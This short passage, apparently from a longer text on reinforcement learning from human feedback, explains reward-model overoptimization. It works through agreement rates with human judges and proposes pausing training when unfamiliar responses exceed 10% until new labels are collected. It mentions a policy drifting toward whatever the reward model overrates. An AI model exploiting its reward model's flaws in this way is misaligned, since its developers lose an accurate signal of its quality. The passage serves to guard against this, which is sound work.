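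The third decision is how far to optimize. If the reward model agrees with judges on 80% of comparisons between familiar responses and 60% of those involving unfamiliar ones, its overall agreement is 79.2% when 4% of comparisons involve unfamiliar responses, and 74% when 30% do. Because training shifts the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, the 60% may also fall. Before training, a developer could decide to pause when the unseen share passes 10%, and resume only after judges have labeled a sample of the new response types and the reward model agrees with the judges about as often as it does on familiar types.
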